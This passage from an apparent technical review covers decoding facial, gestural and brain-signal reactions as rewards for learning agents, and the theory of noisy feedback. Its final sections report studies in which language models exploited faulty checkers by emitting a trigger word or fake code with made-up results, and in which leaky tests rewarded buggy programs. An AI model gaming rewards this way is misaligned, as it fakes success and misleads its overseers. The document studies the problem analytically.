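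Telling people that their expressions mattered raised accuracy by four or five percentage points. The leaderboard raised it by seven or eight, although it gave nobody a reason to perform for the camera. The team tracked 512 points on each face and found that the mouth moved more when visitors knew that their expressions mattered, and that competition increased movement across almost the whole face. A designer who wants clearer reactions may therefore get more from giving people a stake in the outcome, as Cui did with poker chips, than from asking them to make faces.

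Even the 66% in the first condition is probably too high for faces that nobody meant as feedback. Each clip shows a visitor who had just decided to judge Mario and was pressing a key to do so. Between presses, the visitor might have been concentrating or thinking about something else, and the program never had to interpret faces from those moments. Li's team say it is not yet known whether faces are useful when nobody presses a key.

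The team considered it too expensive to let agents learn from live faces while so many problems remained unsolved, such as people smiling for reasons unrelated to the agent. Instead, they took the recording of each visitor's complete training session, replaced every key press with the program's prediction from the face, and trained a new agent on the result. They paused training every 200 steps to test the agent over 20 games.

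In the first three conditions, this agent did only slightly better than one trained on random feedback. With both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces, it scored around 10, compared with around 20 for an agent that received the correct key every time. Finishing a level earns 100 points, so neither agent played well. An accuracy of 73% was barely enough to train an agent in this test.

The scores also fell in the middle of training, even with perfect information about the keys. Visitors first taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level, but later tried to teach him other things, such as picking up mushrooms, which earn no points. An agent could therefore lose points by doing what its trainer wanted. Agents trained on the original feedback recovered, because TAMER gives some feedback more weight than other feedback, but agents that received only "good" or "bad" did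 not. Li and colleagues suggest that a decoder should estimate how strong a reaction is as well as whether it is positive or negative.

Like other replayed recordings, these cannot show how visitors would have reacted to an agent that was learning from their faces.

### Posed and spontaneous reactions as training data

Posed expressions are attractive as training data because they are strong and clearly labeled, but the low accuracy on Hoque's natural clips is a reason not to rely on them. Cui's team point out that many common datasets contain only acted or exaggerated expressions, whereas natural reactions often include small movements that last less than half a second.

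Recording natural reactions does not remove this problem entirely, because the software that measures the face has its own training data. *RFM-HRI* (2026), which presents a new dataset of reactions to failures by medical robots that fetch items, notes that many action-unit detectors were trained on data that does not come from encounters with robots. Such a detector can miss a faint movement, which then never reaches the reaction mapping.

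Training directly on the video would avoid this dependence but needs more data. Cui's team tried it with their 17 viewers, and the network learned nothing beyond how common each reward was. They think they had too few recordings and too little time to tune such a large network.

Posed data are the right choice if the people who use the system will also be posing, though their expressions are then explicit feedback.

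### Nods, head shakes and hand signs

In EMPATHIC, a network that received both head motion and facial action units made better predictions than networks that received only one of them. Nods were among the gestures most clearly linked to good events, and unlike smiles, they seldom express embarrassment or politeness. The viewers sat alone and had no instruction to communicate with the bus, so their nods were probably spontaneous, even though people also nod on purpose to say yes.

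Body movements can also reveal a robot's failures. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) describes an earlier system that used only the head and shoulder movements of people as they built with LEGO, following instructions from a small humanoid robot called Nao. The system could detect technical failures, but it did less well when the robot broke a social norm or when the person was new to the system. A technical failure often leaves someone waiting or looking around for help, while a rude remark may produce no large movement.

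Hand gestures are different because most systems that use them rely on deliberate signs. In *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing*, Alonso (2019) trained a simulated robotic arm with thumbs-up and thumbs-down signs made in front of a motion sensor. The task imitated a problem with artificial hands, which offer several grips and must learn which one the user prefers for each object. Alonso treats such body language as a subtle cue and therefore as implicit feedback, but the signs are explicit feedback because people make them deliberately.

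Alonso's agent learned a value function, an estimate of future reward, that included gestures among its inputs, rather than treating a thumbs-up as a reward of fixed size. If a thumbs-down usually comes shortly before an explicit penalty, the agent learns to predict the penalty from the gesture and can change its grip in time. In preliminary results, agents that received the gestures as input learned much faster than agents that received only explicit feedback. The same approach could work with spontaneous reactions, since the agent learns what each movement predicts, but it still needs some explicit feedback.

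Researchers have continued to study deliberate social signals alongside spontaneous ones. Guangliang Li, who led the Mario study, also contributed to *Human Social Feedback for Efficient Interactive Reinforcement Agent Learning* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020).

Many gesture systems are explicit because people watching a machine usually keep their hands still or use them for something else. A designer who wants frequent hand signals therefore has to ask for them. Agreed signs are also easier to recognise than a shrug or a half-raised hand, which makes them a sensible replacement for buttons.

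### Recent tests of error detection

Since EMPATHIC, much of the work on decoding has concentrated on the simpler task of detecting that a robot has made a mistake. ERR@HRI, a series of public competitions, gives teams the same recordings and tests their programs on people who do not appear in the training data. The organisers provide a baseline program for the teams to beat.

The first competition, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson et al., 2024), used recordings of 23 employees who talked to a robotic well-being coach at their workplace over four weeks. The second, *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira et al., 2025), used 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both running on large language models. The third, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale et al., 2026), used webcam videos of people watching clips of robots and humans.

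The organisers report two main measures, macro F1 and AUC. F1 combines a program's sensitivity with the share of its alarms that are correct, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, "error" and "no error". AUC is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen non-error. A program that guesses each class at random, as often as that class occurs, scores about 0.50 on both measures.

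| Competition | What the baseline had to detect | People in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitale and colleagues | Mistakes by the coach | 5 | Macro F1 0.54 |
| Spitale and colleagues | Awkwardness in the user | 5 | Macro F1 0.57 |
| Spitale and colleagues | Either of these | 5 | Macro F1 0.42 |
| Cao and colleagues | Departures from the robot's intended behaviour | 5 | AUC 0.59 |
| Cao and colleagues | Attempts by the user to correct the robot | 5 | AUC 0.70 |
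| Parreira and colleagues | Whether the viewer is watching a failure | 9 | Macro F1 0.50 |
| Parreira and colleagues | Whether the viewer expects a bad outcome | 6 | AUC 0.56 |

Most of these scores are close to chance, though plain accuracy would have made them look much better. The 2024 baseline detected the coach's mistakes with 71% accuracy, but the coach was making a mistake during only 17% of the test recordings, so a program that never reported one would have been about 83% accurate.

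The best score in the table is for detecting users who were trying to correct the robot, for example by interrupting it. Annotators identified these moments from the user's visible and audible behaviour, so every one contained some behaviour to detect. Many of the corrections were also deliberate, which makes them closer to explicit feedback. Departures from the robot's intended behaviour were harder to detect, partly because users did not react to every one.

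Cao's team also tested the baseline as it would run during a conversation. It caught 39.5% of the robot's errors and raised 163 false alarms. These figures and its F1 score of 0.24 imply that it caught 34 of 86 errors. If the robot lost a point for each alarm, 163 of the 197 penalties would come when it had done nothing wrong. The baseline caught 29% of users' corrections and raised 97 false alarms. The paper's text gives an F1 score of 0.29 for this task, but its table gives 0.13, which fits the counts. The baseline could use speech and the words of the conversation as well as the face, so a robot relying on faces alone would probably have done worse.

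In the 2026 competition, 45 people watched 40 clips of failures and six ordinary clips. The baseline labelled almost everything a failure. It had an F1 score of 0.89 for failures and only 0.11 for ordinary clips, so it would have been useless for telling a robot when it was doing well. In the other task, 29 people watched clips that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end badly. The labels recorded what each person expected, even if that person was wrong. A robot that could detect such expectations might stop before an accident. The baseline barely detected them, with an AUC of 0.56.

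These scores come from fairly simple programs, and better ones are possible. The 2025 baseline was a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The 2026 baselines were small image networks that learned directly from the video, the approach that had failed for Cui's team. In 2025, two teams beat the baseline on each task. In 2026, all three teams that entered valid programs beat the baseline on at least one task, though Parreira and colleagues do not report by how much.

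The people in the 2026 recordings also had little at stake, because they were watching clips of other people's robots, whereas Cui's viewers could lose money whenever the bus hit a car. Weak reactions may therefore explain some of the low scores. A robot in daily use would get both strong and weak reactions, since its owner will care about some of its mistakes and hardly notice others.

Researchers have tried to record reactions more precisely in newer datasets. For *Why the face?* (2025), 30 people watched ten clips of human failures, ten of robot failures and ten in which nothing went wrong, while a wearable camera called NeckFace recorded their faces. Because a third of the clips show no failure, a program has a better chance of learning what an ordinary face looks like than it had with six such clips in 46. The researchers had to exclude five participants, three because they had a badly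 adjusted camera or moved their heads too erratically during calibration, and two because their large earrings shook in front of the lens.

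## Decoding experiments on brain signals

A viewer may have a measurable brain response to a robot's mistake even when their face doesn't move. Most researchers who try to decode that response use EEG, because it registers changes within milliseconds and the equipment is portable and fairly cheap. A few use fNIRS, which is much slower.

### The error-related potential

Neuroscientists first reported the ErrP in the early 1990s, in people who had to choose quickly between buttons and sometimes pressed the wrong one. The review *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) describes a drop in voltage over the front and centre of the scalp 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong press, followed by a rise further back on the head. The size of the rise tends to vary with whether the person noticed the mistake. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance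 of mental typewriters* puts this rise at 200 to 500 milliseconds.

Brain scans and recordings from inside the skull suggest that the drop comes largely from the anterior cingulate cortex, an area deep in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps process attention and emotion. Many researchers think the response occurs when an outcome differs from what the person expected, which would make it similar to the prediction error that many learning programs use to correct themselves.

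People also have ErrPs when a machine makes the mistake, but the timing changes:

| Kind of error | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | Pressing the wrong key | A drop at 50–100 ms after the press, then a rise |
| A machine misreads the person's command | The person chooses right and the cursor goes left | A small rise at about 200 ms after the movement, a larger drop at 250 ms and another rise at 320 ms |
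| The person watches someone or something else go wrong | A robot drops a bottle into the bin for cans | A similar sequence, usually weaker |

Error-related potentials (ErrPs) are harder to decode from people who watch an agent learn than from people who control it. Chavarriaga's team report that people tend to have smaller ErrPs when they only monitor a device than when they control it. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019) puts ErrP decoding accuracy between slightly above chance and about 80%, and cites relatively low accuracy for watched errors. Results from people who were giving commands therefore probably overestimate how well decoding works for people who only watch.

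### What an ErrP leaves out

An ErrP usually indicates that an action was wrong, but not which action would have been right. A machine with only two options can infer that the other one was right. A cursor that can go left, right or up still has two candidates after a wrong move to the left, and a robot arm has far more. The size of the response varies with the importance of the error, but most decoders output only "error" or "no error".

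Surprise can produce similar waves. Poole and Lee describe the P300, a large rise about 300 milliseconds after an event, which researchers associate with surprise and attention. The P300 is larger when the event is rarer. Machine errors are rare in most experiments, so a decoder could be detecting rarity rather than error. Two experiments in Chavarriaga's review tested this by making the machine err on 50% and 40% of trials. The same waves appeared but were smaller, so rarity explains part of their size and the meaning of the event probably explains the rest.

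This is a problem for a learning agent, which makes most of its mistakes early in training. Viewers may come to expect failure when the agent most needs their reactions. Later, a viewer who expects the robot to fail might produce an error-like response when it does something well.

### From electrodes to a probability

Suppose a viewer wears an EEG cap while the sorting robot opens its gripper and drops a bottle into the bin for cans. The decoder uses the next second of brain activity to estimate the probability that the viewer saw an error. *ERP-XTTN* (Wyman and Hirshfield, 2026) compared several decoders on public datasets with the same preparation for each, and its settings work for this example.

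The program filters the signal to keep only the parts that rise and fall between one and ten times per second, which removes slow drift and much of the electrical activity from muscles. The filter uses only past readings, as a live system must. Filters in many published studies also use later readings, so a live decoder could not simply reproduce those studies' accuracy.

The program cuts out the 800 milliseconds of recording after the gripper opens. This piece, called an epoch, contains 206 readings from each of three electrodes along the middle of the head, or 618 numbers in total.

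Each electrode picks up a mixture of brain activity, blinks and other noise. Spatial filtering can cancel some of the noise by taking a weighted sum of the electrode readings. Suppose the error response adds −4 microvolts at the front electrode and −6 at the central one, while a blink adds +10 and +5. The electrodes read +6 and −1, which hides the response. With weights of −0.5 and 1, the blink contributes −5 + 5 = 0 to the sum and the error response contributes 2 − 6 = −4. A common method called xDAWN chooses the weights from training data so that the average response stands out as clearly as possible.

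**Classification.** One approach describes the epoch by its covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of signals rises and falls together. With xDAWN, the table also includes the average responses from training, so it records how closely the new epoch follows them. Riemannian methods compare two such tables, A and B, by the distance

d(A, B) = ‖log(A^(−1/2) B A^(−1/2))‖

For a single signal with variances a and b, this reduces to |log(b/a)|, so a change from 1 to 2 counts as much as a change from 10 to 20. If two people's signals differ only in that one person's are three times as strong, the distances between epochs are the same for both. The program then converts the table to a list of numbers and applies logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability.

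EEGNet, the main alternative, is a small neural network that learns its own filters. It first detects patterns over time, then combinations of electrodes, and finally summarises the results. The version that Wyman and Hirshfield used for three electrodes has only 2,017 trainable parameters, which suits the small datasets in this field.

A decoder might output a probability of 0.75 that the viewer saw an error, which the agent can convert into a negative reward. The decoders took less than three milliseconds per epoch on an ordinary laptop processor, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the 800 milliseconds to pass.

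Accuracy seems to depend less on the choice of classifier than on the participant. Chavarriaga's team found that studies with quite different methods often reported accuracies between 70% and 80%, and thought that variation between the few participants probably explained much of any difference. They also warned that eye movements can inflate accuracy. If a cursor's wrong moves always go left, a classifier can score well by detecting that the viewer looked left, so experimenters need to balance the directions.

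### Robots that move continuously

The gripper in the example opens at a definite moment, but a robot arm's slow drift towards the wrong bin has no such moment, and viewers may notice the problem at different times.

A decoder that relies on the shape of the wave can make serious mistakes when the timing is off. The drop at 250 milliseconds comes only 70 milliseconds before the rise at 320, so if the program marks the start of the event 70 milliseconds too late, the rise appears where the drop should be.

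The program could instead examine one overlapping window after another, but each window is another chance for a false alarm. At ten windows per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 30 false alarms a minute even if the robot made no errors. Most laboratory experiments avoid this problem by showing events at least two seconds apart.

Researchers have tried several ways around this. Chavarriaga's review describes a driving game in which the car moved continuously but hit tokens in the correct lane and barriers in the wrong one, so each collision gave a clear starting point. Decoding was better than chance but worse than with purely separate events. Another team detected errors during continuous movement with electrodes placed directly on the brain, allowing a timing error of several hundred milliseconds. That signal is much cleaner than EEG, but recording it requires surgery,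 which few people would undergo to train a robot.

Decoders can also use the strength of the theta rhythm, a slow oscillation that increases after errors, instead of the exact waveform. In a test with six people, decoders that used this rhythm lost less accuracy when moved to a new task than decoders that used the waveform.

In *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*, Kim, Maurus and colleagues (2022) used a simulated robot that announced an action in words and then pointed. The viewer judged whether the gesture matched the announcement and could notice a mismatch at any point during the gesture. The researchers looked for ErrPs continuously during the interaction.

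Natural robot movements do produce usable brain signals under good conditions. In *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017), people watched a robot arm pour liquid into a cup correctly or incorrectly, and the researchers could decode the outcome from the brain signals of a single trial. In *The role of robot design in decoding error-related information from EEG signals* (2018), 12 people watched a humanoid and a non-humanoid robot either lift a ball or drop it. They sat in a dim, electrically shielded room wearing 128 gel-filled electrodes. Each person completed at least 800 trials, each with a two-second pause and a seven-second clip. That is at least two hours in total, which is probably too much to expect of a household robot's owner.

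### New tasks, days and people

Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*, tested how much the machine's appearance matters. Thirteen people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 11. A white square appeared at the left, right or top of a screen, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. In one version, a cursor then moved towards the square. In the other, a Nao robot in front of the screen turned its head towards it. The researchers made the cursor or robot go the wrong way on 20% of trials in half the blocks and 50% in the others. Because participants were giving commands that the machine seemed to misread, their signals should be stronger than if they had only watched.

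Average accuracy was 90.6% for the cursor and 69.0% for the robot, although the procedure was otherwise the same and both movements lasted 130 milliseconds. The brain responses had similar timing and location in the two versions but were less distinct for the robot. Much of the early research used simple shapes on a screen, so its accuracy figures may not be a good indication of accuracy with robots. Ehrlich and Cheng also used a filter that uses later readings, which a live decoder would have to wait for or do without.

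When the researchers trained a decoder on one version and used it on the other, accuracy fell significantly, even though the same people had done both in a single visit of about an hour. The researchers advise against reusing a decoder without recalibrating it. Each version took 500 trials and about 25 minutes, so recalibrating for every new task would be a burden.

Timing explains part of this loss. Chavarriaga's team discuss a comparison of a cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot in which the ErrPs peaked at different times but did not differ in size or overall shape. A program could therefore correct for the shift and keep most of the old decoder. *Choice of training data for classifier transfer in error related potentials* (2015) found that a shorter window of data also helps. A decoder trained and tested on watched errors did best with data from 160 to 800 milliseconds. For transfer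 between kinds of error, a window ending at 600 milliseconds worked better, because the two responses had similar shapes only up to that point. Xu's team have also moved decoders between video games.

The passage of time seems to be less of a problem for decoders. In two small studies in Chavarriaga's review, they performed as well several months after calibration as they had at first, which is encouraging for a robot with one regular user and a fixed task.

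Calibration also needs examples of errors, and a competent machine makes few. In a typing experiment with nine people, fewer than 4% of keystrokes were wrong. The resulting decoders caught 69% of the errors but also flagged 48% of the correct keystrokes. At an error rate of 2%, collecting 50 examples takes 2,500 actions. Researchers therefore add deliberate mistakes, as Ehrlich and Cheng did, but an owner may not want a new robot to make deliberate mistakes for its first half hour.

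The alternative is a decoder that needs no data from a new user. Wyman and Hirshfield tested this by training on everyone in a dataset except one person, testing on that person, and repeating this for each participant. The table shows AUC, where guessing gives 0.50.

| Kind of error | People | EEGNet, 3 electrodes | xDAWN and Riemannian method, 3 electrodes | EEGNet, all electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
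| The person's own wrong key presses | 40 | 0.869 | 0.793 | 0.951 |
| A cursor misreads a key press (Ehrlich and Cheng's data) | 11 | 0.858 | 0.837 | 0.869 |
| A cursor that the person only watches | 6 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.845 |

These are good results for people whose data was not used in training, and three electrodes are enough to get much of the effect. Scores are lowest for people who were only watching, which fits the smaller signals that Chavarriaga's team describe. But the comparison is rough, because the datasets come from different laboratories and the last has only six people.

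The decoders' accuracy on Ehrlich and Cheng's data may also be inflated. A coloured frame appeared around the square 330 milliseconds after the cursor began to move, green for correct and red for incorrect. An 800-millisecond window that starts with the movement includes 470 milliseconds of the brain's response to that frame. A decoder could have learned to distinguish the responses to red and green, but a robot in a kitchen would not show a coloured frame.

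A good AUC also does not guarantee useful alarms. Suppose a decoder assigns an error probability of 0.45 to all of one person's error trials and 0.2 to all their correct trials. The ranking is perfect, but with an alarm threshold of 0.5, the decoder never detects an error. Wyman and Hirshfield therefore also measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors detected and the share of correct actions not flagged, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. For the people who only watched, EEGNet with all electrodes reached 75%. If it detected 75% of errors and wrongly flagged 25% of correct actions, and the agent erred one time in ten, only a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Adjusting the threshold for each person could help without retraining the decoder.

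Results vary a lot between individuals. The standard deviation of AUC across people in Ehrlich and Cheng's data was about 0.10, so an average of 0.86 can include some people whose signals are decoded almost perfectly and others for whom decoding is not much better than chance. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep learning methods, still calls transfer to new people a fundamental challenge. It describes methods that need no data from the new user as especially relevant to practical use, but they are also difficult to get right.

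People with motor disabilities might benefit most from this decoding, but they are rarely in these datasets. Chavarriaga's review includes one study of six people with motor disabilities, five of whom had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. These five had ErrPs similar to those of healthy participants, and error detection improved their performance with a brain-controlled speller, but only about half as much as it did for healthy people of the same age. This supports the idea that brain signals could help people who cannot press a button, but six patients are too few to show how often it would work.

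### Errors with sound and vibration

Real machines make noise and sometimes vibrate, while most ErrP experiments use only a screen. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether such extra signals help or hinder decoding. Twelve people watched an agent move through a maze. Shortly before each junction, an arrow showed which way the agent should go, and the viewers pressed a button if they thought it had gone the wrong way.

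In some blocks, a tone or vibration at the junction also indicated whether the move was correct. In others, the signals were reversed, so a correct move came with the negative tone or the strong vibration. The researchers used a version of EEGNet with three parallel branches and trained one decoder per person on data from all conditions.

| What the viewer received | Accuracy with matching signals | Accuracy with reversed signals |
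|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 81.7% | – |
| Vision and sound | 88.1% | 82.1% |
| Vision and vibration | 89.9% | 86.3% |
| Vision, sound and vibration | 91.2% | 86.5% (both reversed) |

Reversing the signals significantly lowered accuracy in all three combinations. A robot that makes a cheerful beep during a mistake may therefore be harder to correct through brain signals.

The high accuracies are less convincing. The researchers aligned the error epochs to the button press and the other epochs to the arrival at the junction, so a decoder could do well by detecting finger movement. Liu's team acknowledge this possibility, though the pattern over the scalp did not clearly look like finger movement. The tone and vibration cause a similar problem because they occurred at the exact moment used to align the non-error epochs. The decoder may have partly learned to recognise the brain's response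 to a tone, which could explain why accuracy was higher with the extra signals even when they were reversed.

The comparison between matching and reversed signals is more reliable, because both conditions share these flaws. The study tested each decoder only on the person whose data trained it, so it gives no evidence of how well a decoder works on other people. A strength of the button is that its labels record what each viewer thought was wrong, so a decoder trained on them learns about that person's own judgement. But if the decoder needs the button press to find the right moment, it offers little advantage over the button.

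### Blood oxygen as a slower signal

When part of the brain works harder, more oxygen-rich blood flows to it. An fNIRS device shines infrared light through the forehead and measures how much comes back, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. It is less affected by movement than EEG and locates brain activity more precisely. But the blood-flow response takes about five to seven seconds to develop. A robot that acts once a second takes several more actions in that time, so fNIRS is better suited to judging a stretch of behaviour than a single mistake.

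Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded brain signals from 25 people aged 19 to 27 and released the data publicly. The participants watched or controlled agents in three simulations: a robot arm moving a block, a spacecraft landing between flags, and a bird flying between pipes. Each person completed three or four of the six combinations of simulation and role (watching or controlling), for two to five minutes each. The same group has since used fNIRS to train a robot.

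When people were watching, the agent started with good actions and at some point switched to bad ones for the rest of the run. The robot arm's "suboptimal" behaviour was to move smoothly to the wrong place, while its "worst-case" behaviour was to jerk about and drop or throw the block. The researchers trained decoders to predict three kinds of label:

- a binary label, for optimal or suboptimal behaviour;
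- a three-way label, which adds the worst case;
- a continuous error score, which measures how far each action was from the choices of ten near-optimal policies.

The decoders worked on windows of five to seven seconds, each summarised by 48 numbers such as the mean and slope of each signal. When the test data came from the same people as the training data, the average F1 score was 0.67 for the binary label (guessing would give 0.50) and 0.46 for the three-way label (guessing would give 0.33). Decoders for a single person scored higher, at 0.79 and 0.75, but none of them worked on anyone else.

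For people whose data the decoders had never seen, performance dropped to chance or below. Averaged over the six combinations, F1 was 0.49 for the binary label and 0.29 for the three-way label. Santaniello and colleagues then fine-tuned the decoders by training them a little further on 20% of the new person's data, at most about a minute of recording. The averages rose to 0.55 and 0.41. The researchers report relative increases of 17% and 41%, but the published scores for each combination imply a binary gain closer to 13%. Even after fine-tuning, the binary decoder was only slightly better than chance.

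The gap between familiar and new people was wider for the continuous score. With familiar people, the decoders explained 77% of the variation in the score when participants watched the agent and 81% when they controlled it, but the decoders failed on new people. Fine-tuning on 30% of a person's data helped notably only when people controlled the spacecraft, raising the explained variation from 1% to 23%.

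Some of the success with familiar people may come from how the data were arranged. Six-second windows that start one second apart share five-sixths of their data. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a decoder can score well by recognising the recording. Bad behaviour also continued until the end of a run, and the researchers' filter kept very slow changes in the signal, so a decoder could have associated gradual drift with failure. A stricter test would train the decoder on some runs and test it on others.

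Boredom may have weakened the signals as well. Participants reported less mental effort when watching than when playing, and described watching the spacecraft and the bird as "boring".

None of the three labels measures what participants thought, which is also a limitation of the group's robot-training study. The binary label changes as soon as the agent switches to bad actions, but a viewer may not notice until the spacecraft is visibly off course. The continuous score has another weakness, which is that it averages over the ten policies. If five of them steer left around an obstacle (−1) and five steer right (+1), going left is on average 1 away from their choices, and so is going straight into the obstacle (0). Most viewers would judge those two actions very differently. In ErrP research, *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes an experiment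 in which people instead judged a robot arm by their own subjective criteria. Asking participants to rate a sample of the fNIRS runs would show whether the decoders follow the viewer's opinion or only the agent's change of policy.

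## Theory of noise, delay and differences between people

Decoders of faces and brain signals miss some wrong actions and flag some right ones. Suppose a decoder flags a share s of wrong actions (its sensitivity) and a share f of right ones (its false-alarm rate), and the agent loses one point per flag. A wrong action then earns −s on average and a right one earns −f. With s at 0.75 and f at 0.25, a quarter of the readings are wrong, but the right action still has the better average. An agent that judges each action by its average reward will eventually prefer the right one in every state where s is larger than f.

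### How many reactions an agent needs

If the agent has n independent reactions to each of two actions, the difference between their average rewards has a variance of [s(1 − s) + f(1 − f)]/n. The true gap between them is s − f. For the gap to be k standard errors wide, the agent needs

n = k² × [s(1 − s) + f(1 − f)] / (s − f)²

reactions to each action. At 0.75 and 0.25, the fraction is 0.375/0.25 = 1.5. At 0.60 and 0.40, it is 0.48/0.04 = 12, so the weaker decoder needs eight times as many reactions. If k is 3, that means 14 reactions per action for the better decoder and 108 for the weaker one.

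In the maze game that Xu and colleagues used, the agent could make 71 different wrong moves and made one move every 1.5 seconds. Showing a viewer each wrong move 14 times would take about 25 minutes, and showing each one 108 times would take more than three hours. Watching the right moves would take additional time. An agent that generalises between similar positions would need less of the viewer's time.

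*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) proves a related result for Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state. With two reward levels, the paper's upper bound on the number of samples grows with 1/(s − f)². The bound assumes that the error rates are known and the same in every state, and that the agent uses a corrected reward. For example, if a right action is worth 0 and a wrong one −1, the better decoder's corrected reward is −1.5 for a flag and +0.5 for no flag. Right actions then average 0.25 × (−1.5) + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0 and wrong ones average −1, matching the true rewards. For the weaker decoder, the corrected rewards are −3 and +2. The correction restores the averages, but it makes individual rewards vary more and gives the agent no new information.

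Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study language models that produce several answers to a question and learn from an imperfect automatic checker. If b is the probability of a bad answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the checker's marks, their model gives

db/dt = −η × (s − f)/σ × b²(1 − b)²

When s is larger than f, bad answers die out. When the two are equal, the model drifts, and when s is smaller, bad answers take over. Noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result. This holds for unlimited training, but human viewers will only watch for a limited time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, concludes that random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

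False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a fifth of all actions are errors. If 20 of 100 actions are errors, the better decoder flags 15 of them, along with 20 of the 80 correct actions, so only 43% of its flags mark real errors. A robot that stopped at every flag would interrupt correct actions more often than errors. But an agent that averages the flags for each action can still learn, because s and f do not depend on how common errors are.

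Xu's team chose the decoder's threshold to maximise accuracy on the training data, which can produce too few flags when errors are rare. A designer could instead choose the threshold that minimises n.

### Systematic errors

The results so far assume random errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a checker's errors random if all correct answers are equally likely to be marked wrong and all wrong answers are equally likely to be marked correct. Errors are systematic if they also depend on something about the question or answer other than whether the answer is correct. A decoder's errors might depend on the state, the viewer or the kind of mistake.

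Suppose the can-sorting robot can either drop a can into the right bin with a bang that startles the viewer or slip it quietly into the wrong one. If the decoder flags the noisy success as an error 50% of the time and the quiet mistake 30% of the time, the mistake earns more reward on average. Collecting more data then makes the agent more likely to prefer the mistake. With ten reactions to each action, the noisy success would still come out ahead by luck about one time in eight, but with a hundred of each, it almost never would.

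Overall error rates can hide this reversal. If a fifth of right actions are noisy, a fifth of wrong ones are quiet, and the decoder performs as before on the rest, its overall sensitivity is 0.66 and its false-alarm rate is 0.30, which looks usable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a similar case in training on programming tasks, where incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs. Overall performance hardly suffered, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly in a predictable group of tasks.

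In Xu's data, a brain-signal decoder's accuracy, averaged over viewers, had a mean of 75% for both wrong and right moves, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across wrong moves and 7 across right ones. At two standard deviations below the mean, the decoder would flag a wrong move as wrong 49% of the time and a right move as wrong 39% of the time. It therefore probably still flagged wrong moves more often than right ones for most moves in that maze, but the gap could shrink from 50 percentage points to 10. Accuracy was 77% for moves into a wrong cell and 72% for mistakes that left the agent where it was, so an agent might learn to do nothing when it should act.

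An agent that plans ahead can choose the wrong action even if s is larger than f in every state, because it also chooses which states to visit. Suppose the right route takes four steps through a part of the maze where viewers are tense and f is 0.3, for an expected total reward of −1.2. A wrong turn gives an expected reward of −0.4 and leads to four steps in a calmer part where f is 0.1, for a total of −0.8. The agent therefore takes the wrong turn, even though the decoder flags it more often than the right one.

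When rewards have more than two levels, errors can mislead the agent even if the error rates are the same in every state. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) describes noise by the probability that each reward level turns into each other level, and points out that such noise can change which policy is best. Viewers of the Robotaxi game reacted similarly when the agent hit a roadblock (−1) and a parked car (−5), so a decoder that cannot distinguish the two might score both as −3. Suppose the agent must choose between certainly hitting a roadblock and a 50% chance of hitting a parked car. It should hit the roadblock, because the expected rewards are −1 and −2.5. With the decoded rewards, they become −3 and −1.5, so the agent would risk hitting the car.

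The effect of a systematic error also depends on whether it penalizes right behavior or rewards wrong behavior. Egashira's team trained language models on arithmetic using a checker with built-in faults. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and reached nearly normal accuracy. When it accepted any answer containing a particular word, the models learned to produce the word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy stopped at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. It fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", because the models wrote imitation code with made-up results. By analogy, a robot that startles people when it works noisily may learn to work quietly, which does no harm. Mistakes that viewers never notice are more dangerous because the robot can repeat them without penalty.

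No method can correct every possible systematic error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that no agent can be sure of doing well without some assumption about how rewards become corrupted. Wang's team avoid this result by assuming fixed error rates. They also show how to estimate these rates by treating the most common reading for each action as the true one. If viewers react to a mistake only 40% of the time, this procedure would classify the mistake as a correct action.

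Designers can look for systematic errors by measuring s and f separately for each type of event, and can add explicit feedback as a check, though they may need a lot of it. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth training step made a permanent plateau temporary, but preventing a collapse required using the checker on every second step.

### The offset problem

A decoder can rank every action correctly and still set the average reward too high. If the decoded error probability p is 0.2 after an acceptable step, the reward is 0.3 under the formula 0.5 − p and 0.8 under 1 − p. Kim and colleagues used the first formula for their simulated arm. When the average reward is too high, an agent whose run ends when it succeeds may collect more reward by making acceptable but pointless moves than by finishing.

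Let c be the reward for an acceptable step, B the bonus for success and γ the discount factor. Finishing now earns c + B, while lingering forever earns c/(1 − γ). Finishing is better only if

B > γc/(1 − γ)

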